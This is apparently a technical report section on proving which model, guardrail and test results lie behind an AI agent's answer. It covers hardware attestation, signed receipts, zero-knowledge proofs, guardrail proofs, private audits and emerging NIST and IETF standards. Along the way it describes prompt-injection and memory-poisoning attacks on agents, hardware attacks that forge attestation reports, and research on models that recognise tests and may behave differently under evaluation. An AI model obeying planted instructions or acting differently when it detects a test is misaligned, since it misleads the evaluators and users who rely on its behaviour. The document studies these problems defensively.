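Remote attestation starts from the machine instead of the text, with hardware-backed evidence of what B's machine has loaded. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a processor-protected area whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to read or change. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine in this way. The process works like this:

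1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the first piece of software before running it. Engineers call the resulting digest a measurement.
2. Each piece of software hashes the next before starting it, from the firmware to the program that runs the model. The machine adds each new component $c$ to a register:
$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, H(c))$$
Since the old value goes into the new one, software that starts later cannot erase the trace of what started earlier.
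3. A's verifier sends a nonce.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the nonce, the measurements and the version of its own firmware. The chip maker has certified the signing key, which is supposed to stay out of the owner's reach.
5. The verifier traces the signature to the chip maker and checks the nonce. It also checks that the firmware is up to date and that nobody has switched on a debug mode, which would let the owner look inside.
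6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the digests that the expected software should produce.
7. The verifier passes the result to A, and A decides whether to act on B's answer.

The IETF's RATS architecture (Remote Attestation Procedures, RFC 9334) gives names to the parties:

| Role | Task | In the valve purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | B's machine |
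| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its keys | Intel, AMD or Nvidia |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the expected digests | The developers of the runtime and the model |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values | A service that A trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A |

RATS also describes two ways to route the messages. In the passport model, B sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to A. B can show the same result to all its partners until it expires, but the result may be hours old. In the background-check model, B sends the evidence to A, and A forwards it to the verifier. A can then require the evidence to include a fresh nonce from A, but the verifier has to be available each time and learns that A deals with B. A might accept a passport for a price comparison and require a background check before its agent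 spends 5,000 euros.

### Graphics processors and session keys

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and an ordinary trusted execution environment doesn't protect GPU memory. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have their own protected mode and signed report. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100, a Hopper GPU. The protected system produced 2.9% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% less with a single request.

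Two genuine reports still don't prove that they came from the machine that answers A. B could run the large model on one machine, send A that machine's reports, and answer from a cheaper machine.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, close this gap in a system called Omega. The protected machine first checks the GPU's report and sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU. It then generates a session key pair and asks the main processor to include three values in its own signed report:

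$$\left(n_A,\; H(\text{GPU report}),\; H(pk_{\text{session}})\right)$$

The nonce $n_A$ shows that the report is fresh. The second value ties the GPU to this machine. The third ties the session key to the machine, so when A encrypts its request with a secret derived from that key, another, cheaper machine can't read the request.

As with TLS, messages protected by a shared secret would not convince an auditor. To produce a record that outsiders can check, the machine needs a signing key whose public half appears in the hardware report.

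### Omega and Agent Trust Infrastructure

Omega also runs many agents in one protected virtual machine, because each machine takes about 18 seconds to start. The machine has three levels of privilege. A small monitor has the most, and a platform below it manages the agents and checks their tool calls and messages against a policy. The agents and the model service have the least. An agent's owner can add a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to a standard model, and Omega measures the adapter too.

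A user checks the platform once. For each task, Omega then measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these with the stored measurements of the model and the agent's code. Checking the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while each task's input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Most of this can happen in advance. Each agent turn took on average 36% longer than in unprotected containers, not counting the time for measurements.

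Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to confirm that if a user accepts the protocol's final report, the result came from a genuine Omega instance. This assumes that the reports from the processor and GPU are reliable.

In tests with poisoned instructions, 98% of the attacks worked without a policy and none worked with one. But the policies were written for the attacks in the test, and one of the five attack types failed only if the user refused to confirm the action. The agent using the largest model made the correct tool call 81% of the time under attack with the policy on, compared with 99% without an attack.

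The biggest gap is that the prototype lacks the full design's isolation between privilege levels and its measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the isolation would add at most 0.03% to running time. That estimate may well be right, but nobody has yet tested the security of the complete system.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) focuses on agents from different organisations. In its design, the caller's organisation writes the approved model and tools, and a digest of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), into the agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiver compares the report with the token.

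They tested the checks in a simulation of eight universities' offices. In one attack, they secretly replaced the model behind a registrar's agent with GPT-3.5-Turbo. This succeeded in every trial without the check, because the substitute did the agent's job, and in none with it. The check also helped the system stop altered system prompts, raising the share it caught from 27% to 100%. It made no difference to prompt injection attacks, about half of which failed either way.

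These results show that the comparison works when the reported values are true. The simulation ran in a single process, which compared the agent's configuration with stored values and produced no signed hardware reports. Comparing the model and tools took 0.2 microseconds, whereas Omega took 15.6 seconds to attest a model. ATI also identifies a tool by its module and function name, so a function that was changed but kept the same name would presumably pass.

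Nguyen and Husain also released a software package that does produce signed reports, but the agent's host writes them, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify them. B would control both the list of approved values and the report. ATI could alert A if someone at B changed the prompt by mistake, but not if B deliberately served a cheaper model.

### Linking a model to one answer

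A hardware report describes a machine, so A still needs something that connects the machine to "12.50". *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed record for a single model call. The record contains digests of the model, the request, the response and the hardware report, as well as the report's measurements. The signing key is created inside the trusted execution environment, and the hardware report contains the public key or a digest that covers it. The machine may use this key only for these records.

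A's verifier first checks the record's signature and fields. If A wants to know what hardware and software produced the record, the verifier must then do the following:

1. Fetch the hardware report, check that its digest matches the record, and verify the chip maker's signature.
2. Check that the report vouches for the key that signed the record.
3. Compare every measurement in the record with the report, byte for byte.
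4. Decide whether those measurements belong to acceptable software on up-to-date hardware.
5. Check the nonce, or check that nobody has presented the same record before.

The fourth check is easy to get wrong. On Intel's TDX, the measurements that identify the application are optional in the record. If A doesn't require them, it may learn that B has a genuine protected machine but not which program the machine runs.

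Even when all five checks succeed, the model digest alone doesn't prove that the weights it identifies ran, as Tsyrulnikov explains. The hardware measures the program, but the program supplies the model digest. A can rely on the digest only if someone trustworthy has read the program's code and found that it hashes the weights it loads and signs only answers computed from them. The hardware report also usually dates from when the program started, so it is not fresh evidence about each answer.

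The other major limit is that the format doesn't cover GPUs, which do most of the computing for a large model. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting such a record as evidence that a GPU was in protected mode.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain. The provider signs a Merkle root of the training documents, then a digest of the weights that refers to that root. If the provider quantises the model, a further record gives digests and error measurements for each layer. The next record connects the deployed weights to a signing key, which is used to sign every answer together with the weights' digest. An auditor can follow the digests from an answer back to the training data.

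| | Tsyrulnikov | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies the model | Digest of the weights or of a list of model files | Digest of the weights, linked to quantisation and training records |
| Signing key | Created inside a trusted execution environment, if the record is to serve as hardware evidence | Named in a record signed by the provider |
| Hardware evidence | Main processor only; detailed rules for checking it | A field for a GPU report, but no step for checking it |
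| Nonce | Optional, chosen by the party checking | Chosen by the provider |
| Status in October 2026 | Individual draft, valid until January 2027 | Individual draft, expired on 2 October |

The missing hardware check matters most. Without it, an auditor who followed Sharif's procedure would be verifying the provider's statements about itself. If the provider signed the large model's digest but ran the small model, every check would succeed. There is also a practical error in how customers are supposed to rebuild the signed data from the response and its headers. The headers leave out the model version and the deployment identifier, which are both signed, so customers would have to get these values some other way before they could verify anything.

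Rotzin's *AFiR* (2026) uses no special hardware. The operator signs the model's digest with ML-DSA-65, a quantum-resistant scheme, and Rotzin lists model substitution among the threats this covers. But he also writes that trust depends on how the operator manages its keys, so A is again relying on B's word. The claimed record size of 384 bytes also can't include the signature, which is more than eight times as long.

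### Hardware attacks and closed models

Several attacks published since 2025 undermine the hardware reports. Battering RAM, from autumn 2025, used a device that cost about $50 to break the protections of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published that October, did the same for under $1,000 on newer servers with DDR5 memory, including those with Intel's TDX. In some cases the researchers obtained the keys that sign hardware reports, even on fully updated machines. With such a key, B could sign a report for software that never ran.

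These attacks require physical access to the server, which chip makers exclude from what they promise to prevent. Bodea and colleagues exclude it as well. The exclusion is reasonable if the threat is a hacker on the network or another customer of the same cloud, but it can leave A exposed, because the party A doubts may own the machine. A is safer if B rents the server from a large cloud provider, since B then can't open the case and the provider has little interest in the price of valves. But the attestation report doesn't normally show where the machine is, so the cloud provider would have to confirm that the chip is one of its own.

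Remote attestation also requires A to trust the chip maker instead of B. This is often better for A, because Intel or Nvidia would risk losing far more by helping B cheat than B could pay them. But when the evidence comes from both a processor and a GPU, A has to trust both makers. Each report covers a different part of the machine, so a flaw in either could let B cheat.

Obtaining reference values is a more ordinary obstacle. For an open model, anyone can download the weights and compute the digest. A company with a closed model can publish a digest without revealing the weights, and A can then tell whether today's answer came from the same weights as yesterday's. The digest doesn't show that the weights belong to the model the company says it is selling, so an outside examiner with access to the weights would have to confirm this. If B rents the closed model through an API, B's hardware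 report covers only its runtime, and evidence about the model has to come from the provider. Cai and colleagues regard adoption by providers as the main barrier.

Updates make the list of reference values hard to maintain. Every new driver, runtime or model changes a measurement, and if A's list is out of date, its verifier will reject an honest machine. Developers could publish signed reference values before each release and register them in a transparency log, so that no customer gets a secret version with its own list. Omega also helps by measuring the agent's code and the model separately, so a change to the code doesn't require measuring the model again. A could instead accept any version that the developer has signed, which is less work, but A must then trust anyone who can use the developer's key.

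### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without relying on a chip maker or revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment $c$, which fixes the weights $W$ without disclosing them. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it then proves that

$$\exists\, W:\quad \mathrm{Commit}(W) = c \quad\text{and}\quad f_W(x) = y$$

where $f_W$ is the model's calculation, including any random choices. If the provider ran a smaller model, it could not feasibly construct a valid proof for the large one's commitment. A hardware attack like TEE.fail wouldn't help it.

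The drawback is the computing time. Rotzin estimates that a proof takes minutes to hours per answer and that the largest practical model has about 100 million parameters, but gives no source and has a competing product. The size limit is too low. zkLLM, a 2024 paper, reports proofs for models with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, each smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, a system called zkPyTorch needed about 150 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At that speed, a dozen tokens take half an hour, and B's example record would expire before the proof was ready. Omega, by comparison, needed about 0.2 seconds to measure a task's input and output.

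The proof also covers only the model's calculation, so it doesn't show which tools B's runtime called or whether anyone changed C's reply before it reached the model. Hardware evidence about the runtime would still be useful for checking both.

Proofs could be more practical after a dispute has begun. Rotzin suggests signing answers immediately and producing zero-knowledge proofs later for high-value operations. A's contract could require B to keep the full prompt and the random choices behind each answer, and to prove on request that the advertised model produced it. B would then need the extra computing time only for the few answers A challenges, though the proof would come after A's agent had ordered the valves.

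## Can an attestation vouch for how a model behaves?

Suppose B proves that the model it advertises wrote "12.50". A still doesn't know whether B's agent compared the suppliers properly, or whether it will ignore a planted instruction next week. A would like a signed statement that the agent does what its instructions say. Several similar-sounding statements need different evidence and establish much less.

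| Signed statement | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These weights ran | A hardware report or zero-knowledge proof tied to the answer | Whether the answer is any good |
| This guardrail ran | A hardware report covering the guardrail and the program that sends every message through it | Whether the guardrail caught the problem |
| This model scored 98% on this test | Signed digests of the model, the test and the score | How the model does on anything else |
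| This agent will act within its instructions | Knowledge of how it will respond to every input it may receive | Nobody has this evidence |

A machine can sign a record of which weights ran, whether a guardrail ran and what score an evaluation produced, because these things have already happened. But how an agent will act depends on inputs that don't exist yet, some of which an attacker may write. An agent with the right weights, a working guardrail and a perfect score can therefore still give a wrong price tomorrow.

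Otsuka and colleagues call this the semantic intent gap and consider it the most fundamental of the five gaps in their survey. In their example, an attacker uses prompt injection to take over an agent, which then copies sensitive records out of a database. Remote attestation confirms that the agent's code is unchanged, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that the agent had permission to use the database. Both results are correct, but neither explains why the agent copied the records.

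Otsuka and colleagues also discuss behavioural contracts, which attach formal rules to an agent's identity and can shut the agent down when it breaks one. But the rules cover only observable behaviour, so an agent can obey all of them while working towards the wrong goal. The paper leaves open whether cryptography can ever prove intent.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks those that break its rules. B could advertise one and then switch it off to save money. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way for B to show that it didn't. Their design puts the guardrail inside a wrapper, an open-source program that handles everything going into and out of the agent:

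1. B starts the wrapper in a trusted execution environment, and the hardware computes a measurement $m$ of the wrapper, including the guardrail and its settings.
2. B loads its own agent into the wrapper. The hardware doesn't measure the agent, so B can keep its design secret.
3. A sends a request $x$. The agent works on it under the guardrail, and the wrapper releases the response $r$.
4. The hardware signs a report containing $m$ and the digest $d = H(x, r)$.
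5. A computes the expected measurement from the wrapper's public code and compares it with $m$. A also hashes its own copies of the request and response, compares the result with $d$, and verifies the signature on the report.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on chat platforms. They ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

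| Step | Ordinary server | Trusted execution environment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the response (safety prompts) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the response (factual questions) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing the signed report took about another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, mainly because the protected version needs far more memory. In 210 simulated attacks, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the report or the text of the response, and the user's checks caught every attempt.

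They warn against presenting any of this as proof of safety. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also test ways around the guardrail until one works, because its code is public. The agent could bypass the guardrail if a flaw in the wrapper let it run commands, so they suggest loading only prompts, not executable code.

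The prototype also has narrower gaps. Llama Guard and the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside services, so the report covers the wrapper's calls to them but not the model weights that produced the answers. The chat version signs the response without the request, so B could pass off a signed answer as the reply to a different question. In the published example conversation, the signed text doesn't match the reply on the screen. This may be an error in preparing the figure, but a user who hashed the displayed reply would have to reject it.

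The method works better when the guardrail is a simple rule. Suppose the wrapper blocks any order that would take the day's total above 5,000 euros, and the agent has no other way to place orders. Evidence that this rule ran is then close to evidence that the agent stayed within its budget. Many instructions, such as "compare the suppliers fairly", can't be turned into a rule like this, so B would have to rely on a guardrail that can only estimate whether the agent complied.

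### Running a test inside trusted hardware

An evaluator who wants to test a closed model faces a standoff. The evaluator won't hand over its questions, because the model's owner could train on them, and the owner won't hand over the weights. Outsiders also have to take somebody's word for the score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address both problems by running the test in a trusted execution environment, in three steps:

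1. If the model is too large for the protected machine, the machine first makes a quantised copy and signs the digests of both versions.
2. The owner and the evaluator each check the machine's hardware report and upload their files in encrypted form. The machine runs the test and publishes one overall result in a transparency log, with digests of the model, the test code and the questions.
3. When a customer later uses the model, a protected machine checks that the model's digest matches the log. It then signs a record linking the model, the test result, the customer's prompt and the answer.

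The third step matters most to A, because without it B could have one model tested and use another.

The prototype ran a quantised Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an unprotected GPU. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper gives a factor of 21.7, but according to its own price table this applies to an ordinary processor without the protection.)

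Testing a quantised copy creates another difficulty, because its score may differ from the original's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the copy got 51.4% of the questions right, while the version on the GPU got 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to lower precision and a different context size. The signed digests can prove that one model came from the other, but not that the two would score the same.

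Protected GPUs have since removed much of the slowdown. Cai and colleagues measured only a modest one on a small model, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports one near zero for a model with 70 billion parameters. Schnabl and colleagues could not spread a model over several protected GPUs, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs.

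Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, use an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 to produce what they call a proof of evaluation. The hardware signs digests of the model, the test questions and the score, along with the GPU's own report. It also covers the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. A large test set may have to stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could swap questions after the machine has hashed them. The machine therefore hashes each question $d_i$ with its position $i$ at the moment it reads the question, and multiplies the results in a finite field:

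$$\mathrm{MSH} = \prod_i h(d_i \,\Vert\, i)$$

The product doesn't depend on the order in which the machine reads the questions, but replacing or relabelling any question changes it. Measuring added between 0.1% and 11% to the running time on the same protected machine, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The standard proof doesn't list a system prompt or tools as separate inputs, and a test of an agent would need both, though developers can add their own measurements.

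Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) went further in *Double Blind Evals* and tested a company's closed model with another organisation's private questions. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the evaluation institute AVERI supplied prompts that no model had processed, taken from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Both went into a protected H100 machine on Google's cloud. In the general design, each side may hide parts of its code if those parts call only approved functions that can't send data out.

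Google's code did not fully meet this condition. Replacing its proprietary parts would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. Google's services also signed and checked the hardware report, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intends. The paper gives no score for the model. Still, the pilot shows that two organisations can now run such a test together. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are bigger obstacles to such tests than computing costs.

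### What a thousand clean tests show

Suppose B's agent passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The usual 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%. For $n$ tests,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
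|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | about 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The agent may be much better than the bound, but 1,000 tests without a failure can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that gives a wrong price once in 400 tasks.

The tests also have to be independent. If an evaluator writes 50 questions and rewords each one 20 times, an agent that gets one version right will probably get the others right too. In the worst case, the 1,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 50, and the bound rises to 5.8%.

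Retries also weaken the result. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading AI company tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best. Suppose B did the same with 27 versions that each fail 0.3% of the time. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, but the chance that at least one does is about 75%. A therefore needs to know how many times B took the test.

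An average failure rate is also a poor guide to how well a model will resist attacks. If each attempt independently has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, and once they find a sentence that works, they can reuse it.

### Why use stops resembling the test

The bound applies only if B's agent gets the same kinds of tasks in use as it got in the test. There are at least four reasons it might not.

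The prompts change. B may add a line to the system prompt telling the agent to be brief, and the agent may then leave out conditions such as "for orders above 10,000 euros". Customers will also ask questions the evaluator never thought of.

Tools change what the agent reads and what it can do. An agent that only compares prices can at worst mislead A, but if B connects it to a payment service, it can spend money because of the same mistake. C can also rewrite its tool's description, or a supplier can plant an instruction in a product page, without any change to the agent's own configuration.

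Memory makes each task depend on earlier ones. A test usually starts with an empty memory, but an agent on its hundredth task may have stored notes from the previous 99. If one of those notes records a false price that someone planted on a web page, the agent could repeat it long after the page is gone.

Updates can replace the agent that was tested. B may install a new model, or the provider behind B's API may change the model without telling B. For reasons like these, Otsuka and colleagues regard any assessment at a single point in time as incomplete.

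A can detect some of these changes by comparing digests of the model, system prompt, tool list and stored memory with those from the test, but these digests don't cover new text the agent reads during a task.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a realistic test may fail to predict behaviour if the model can tell that it is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. They chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20, because wording that worked well for one model could leave another performing near chance.

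The results are AUROC scores, which measure the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best.

Some of the variation had nothing to do with recognising tests. For example, every model found transcripts written by Claude models more like real use, and Li and colleagues could only partly correct for this. They also asked the models directly, so the study measures whether a model can recognise a test, but not whether it thinks about this unprompted or behaves differently as a result.

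Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models said that they were being tested. But models may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

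Suppose B's agent recognises 80% of the tests (an assumed figure), never fails those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only 200 of the 1,000 tests then provide information about real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.5%, or up to 15,000 failures in a million uses. If the agent recognises every test, 1,000 clean results set no limit on its failure rate in real use.

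A test can also make an agent look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it realises that nothing real is at stake.

### The case for and against behavioural credentials

A behavioural credential would be a signed statement of an agent's test results, which B could show to its partners. A could then compare B with a rival using results from the same test under the same conditions, instead of relying on their marketing. Hardware evidence would also rule out honest mistakes, such as attaching a result to the wrong version of a model.

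A credential could also help settle liability. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car accident, where the operator could prove in court that the model driving the car had passed the audit. A customer with a signed harmful answer from an audited model could likewise show a regulator that the audit missed something. The credential wouldn't decide who pays, but the parties would no longer have to argue over which model was running.

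Early withdrawal may be the most valuable use. If one of B's customers finds a serious failure, the evaluator can withdraw the credential for every agent with the same configuration, much as an authority revokes a stolen key. Otsuka and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no credential with a confidence score that would fall as an agent's observed behaviour departs from what its operator declares, so that operators could step in before a serious violation. They describe the score only in outline, and somebody would have to decide whose reports count towards it.

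The main argument against such credentials is that people will read more into them than they contain. Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgement of a guardrail because they won't examine it themselves. A "guardrail verified" badge would be accurate even if the guardrail missed 46% of unsafe content. A's purchasing software could make the same mistake if it reduced the credential to a pass or fail.

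Once customers demand a particular score, developers also have a reason to tune their agents to the test. Agents can also become tuned to it by accident, when test questions leak into training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Keeping the questions private helps, but a developer who can rerun the test many times still learns from the scores.

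Schnabl and colleagues suggest that developers could pay for audits, since regulators have limited resources. But if B also chooses the evaluator, evaluators have a reason to offer an easy test. Trusted hardware can confirm that B's agent scored 98% on the stated questions, but not that the questions were hard enough to make that score meaningful.

These objections are strongest against a general label such as "safe agent" and weaker against a credential that states one result and its conditions, which lets A judge whether the test is relevant to buying valves. A should choose which tests and evaluators it accepts, and ideally B's customers would share the cost.

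### What a modest credential would state

No standard defines such a credential. The example below puts one together from the parts in this section, with invented names and shortened digests:

```json
{
  "type": "behaviour-test-result",
  "configuration": {
    "model": "sha256:7a1d...",
    "system_prompt": "sha256:03be...",
    "tools": "sha256:c44f...",
    "guardrail": "sha256:91e0...",
    "initial_memory": "empty"
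  },
  "test": {
    "name": "supplier-comparison-3",
    "digest": "sha256:5d28...",
    "failure_means": "wrong price or omitted condition"
  },
  "result": {
    "independent_trials": 1000,
    "failures": 0,
    "upper_bound_95": "0.003",
    "earlier_attempts": 2
  },
  "evaluator": "evaluator.example",
  "paid_by": "firm-b.example",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-01T00:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-30T00:00:00Z",
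  "withdraw_if": [
    "test questions leak",
    "evaluator finds an error in the test",
    "reported failure rate in use exceeds 0.3%"
  ]
}
```

The evaluator signs the credential, and B's records refer to it by digest. The configuration is the most important part, because if B changes the system prompt, the digests no longer match and the credential stops applying without anyone withdrawing it. A still needs hardware evidence that B's machine is running this configuration. If B rents a closed model, the credential may have to identify the model by the provider's version name instead of a digest, which is weaker evidence.

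The definition of failure keeps B from advertising the result as a general judgement of its agent. A can use the number of earlier attempts to discount a result that B obtained on the twenty-seventh try, though the evaluator can count only the attempts it knows about. The `paid_by` field discloses the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

A credential for an agent that changes often should expire soon. The 90 days in the example are arbitrary, and no research cited here shows how quickly a test result goes out of date.

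The grounds for withdrawal should include numbers where possible. If B's agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, a failure rate of 0.3% would produce about 30 failures. If customers report 60, chance is very unlikely to be the reason, and the evaluator should withdraw the credential while it investigates. Customers won't notice every wrong price, so the true number is probably higher. The evaluator should decide whether to withdraw the credential, because B would lose business by withdrawing its own. A's verifier could then check the credential's status the same way it checks a key's.

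The credential gives A a reason to send the price comparison to B rather than to an untested rival. Before A's agent spends 5,000 euros, A should still have ordinary software check B's price against C's signed reply and enforce the spending limit.

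## Who is writing the standard, and does any law require it?

Firms A and B could agree on the record's fields, the checks and the rules for keys in a private contract. But B's next customer might want different fields, and B would then have to maintain a separate system for each partner. A common standard would avoid this, but each body working on one covers only part of the problem. By mid-2026, no body had ratified a single standard even for the narrower problem of agent identity, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026).

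### NIST's project on agent identity

In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstration systems from commercial products, is responsible for this work. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper dated 5 February. The candidate standards included OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, and the project would exclude language models that take no actions.

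Two of the paper's questions, listed in the law firm Hogan Lovells' note *Shaping the future of AI security*, bear directly on signed records. The first is how organisations can make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way. The second is how they can preserve accountability when a human approved the action. A log can't fully solve the first problem, because B's runtime can sign what the model wrote about its plans, but the signature doesn't show that the model had those plans.

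Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, says the agency usually starts such projects once the standards are more mature. This time it asked for advice first and received about 650 emails, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's conference report, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST then decided to cover consumers' agents as well as enterprises'.

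In August, NIST argued in a blog post that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. NIST had seen people share their own credentials with their agents instead. If an employee at A does this, the supplier's log will show that the employee ordered the 400 valves, and A may be unable to prove otherwise.

The ten tenets followed on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). (NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI, because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use the term.) Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Those that matter most for records and delegation come to this:

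- Each agent has its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and an investigator can trace it back to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- A person gets involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A tamper-evident trail records the agent's actions, and the agent cannot alter it.

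The fourth point supports keeping A's spending limit in ordinary software, where a planted sentence can't change it. NIST also doesn't think guardrails alone are enough and wants several of the tenets to work together against a confused deputy attack.

B could meet the last point with a log that its agent can't change but its administrators can, which would give A no protection from B. The tenets are principles for building identity systems, so it isn't surprising that they don't require more, but a firm could follow them and still keep logs that its partners can't rely on.

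NIST acknowledges that present standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and its project aims to close the gap. The final product will be a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series, with example systems, architectures and details of how NIST's laboratory built them. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, still invites comments, which NIST now reviews on a rolling basis instead of by a deadline. The guide could show A and B how to combine existing products, and NIST plans to pass what it learns to the standards bodies, but the guide won't oblige private firms to do anything.

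### The IETF's two attempts at a group

Most of the record formats compared earlier are individual drafts, which become standards only if the IETF takes them up, normally through a working group. Work on logging is further along. The SCITT architecture has been published, and a working group is developing its programming interface. The WIMSE group has taken up agent authentication. Neither group's documents define what B's record of a price comparison must contain or how to link it to C's.

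A new IETF working group often begins with a founding session called a "birds of a feather" meeting. Kühlewind (2026) requested one in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* on 22 May and revised the request twice within a week. The IETF declined it on 6 July. The public history of the request gives no reason, so the cause could as easily be a crowded agenda as doubts about the idea. The audit architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed, which is the work closest to A's problem, therefore did not get its own founding session.

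A session on agent communication protocols did take place, in Vienna on 23 July. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) gives the results of a show of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
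| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Taken literally, the results mean that participants endorsed a charter but rejected its scope. Presumably many wanted a group and expected to fix the charter later. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, also warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete". The last row is the main concern, because a protocol that few firms build won't help A and B. More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement the result.

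The show of hands was not binding. The chairs still had to confirm consensus on a mailing list and reopen the scope for revision. The IETF's steering group must also approve a charter before a working group exists.

The proposed protocol would sit between A2A or MCP and the protocols that carry their messages. It would let several parties start, pause, resume or cancel a shared task. In the proponents' example, a traveller cancels the hotel but keeps the flight, and the cancellation has to reach every agent involved. Identity and authorisation would stay with the WIMSE and OAuth groups. B's signed record was therefore not among the proposed group's planned deliverables.

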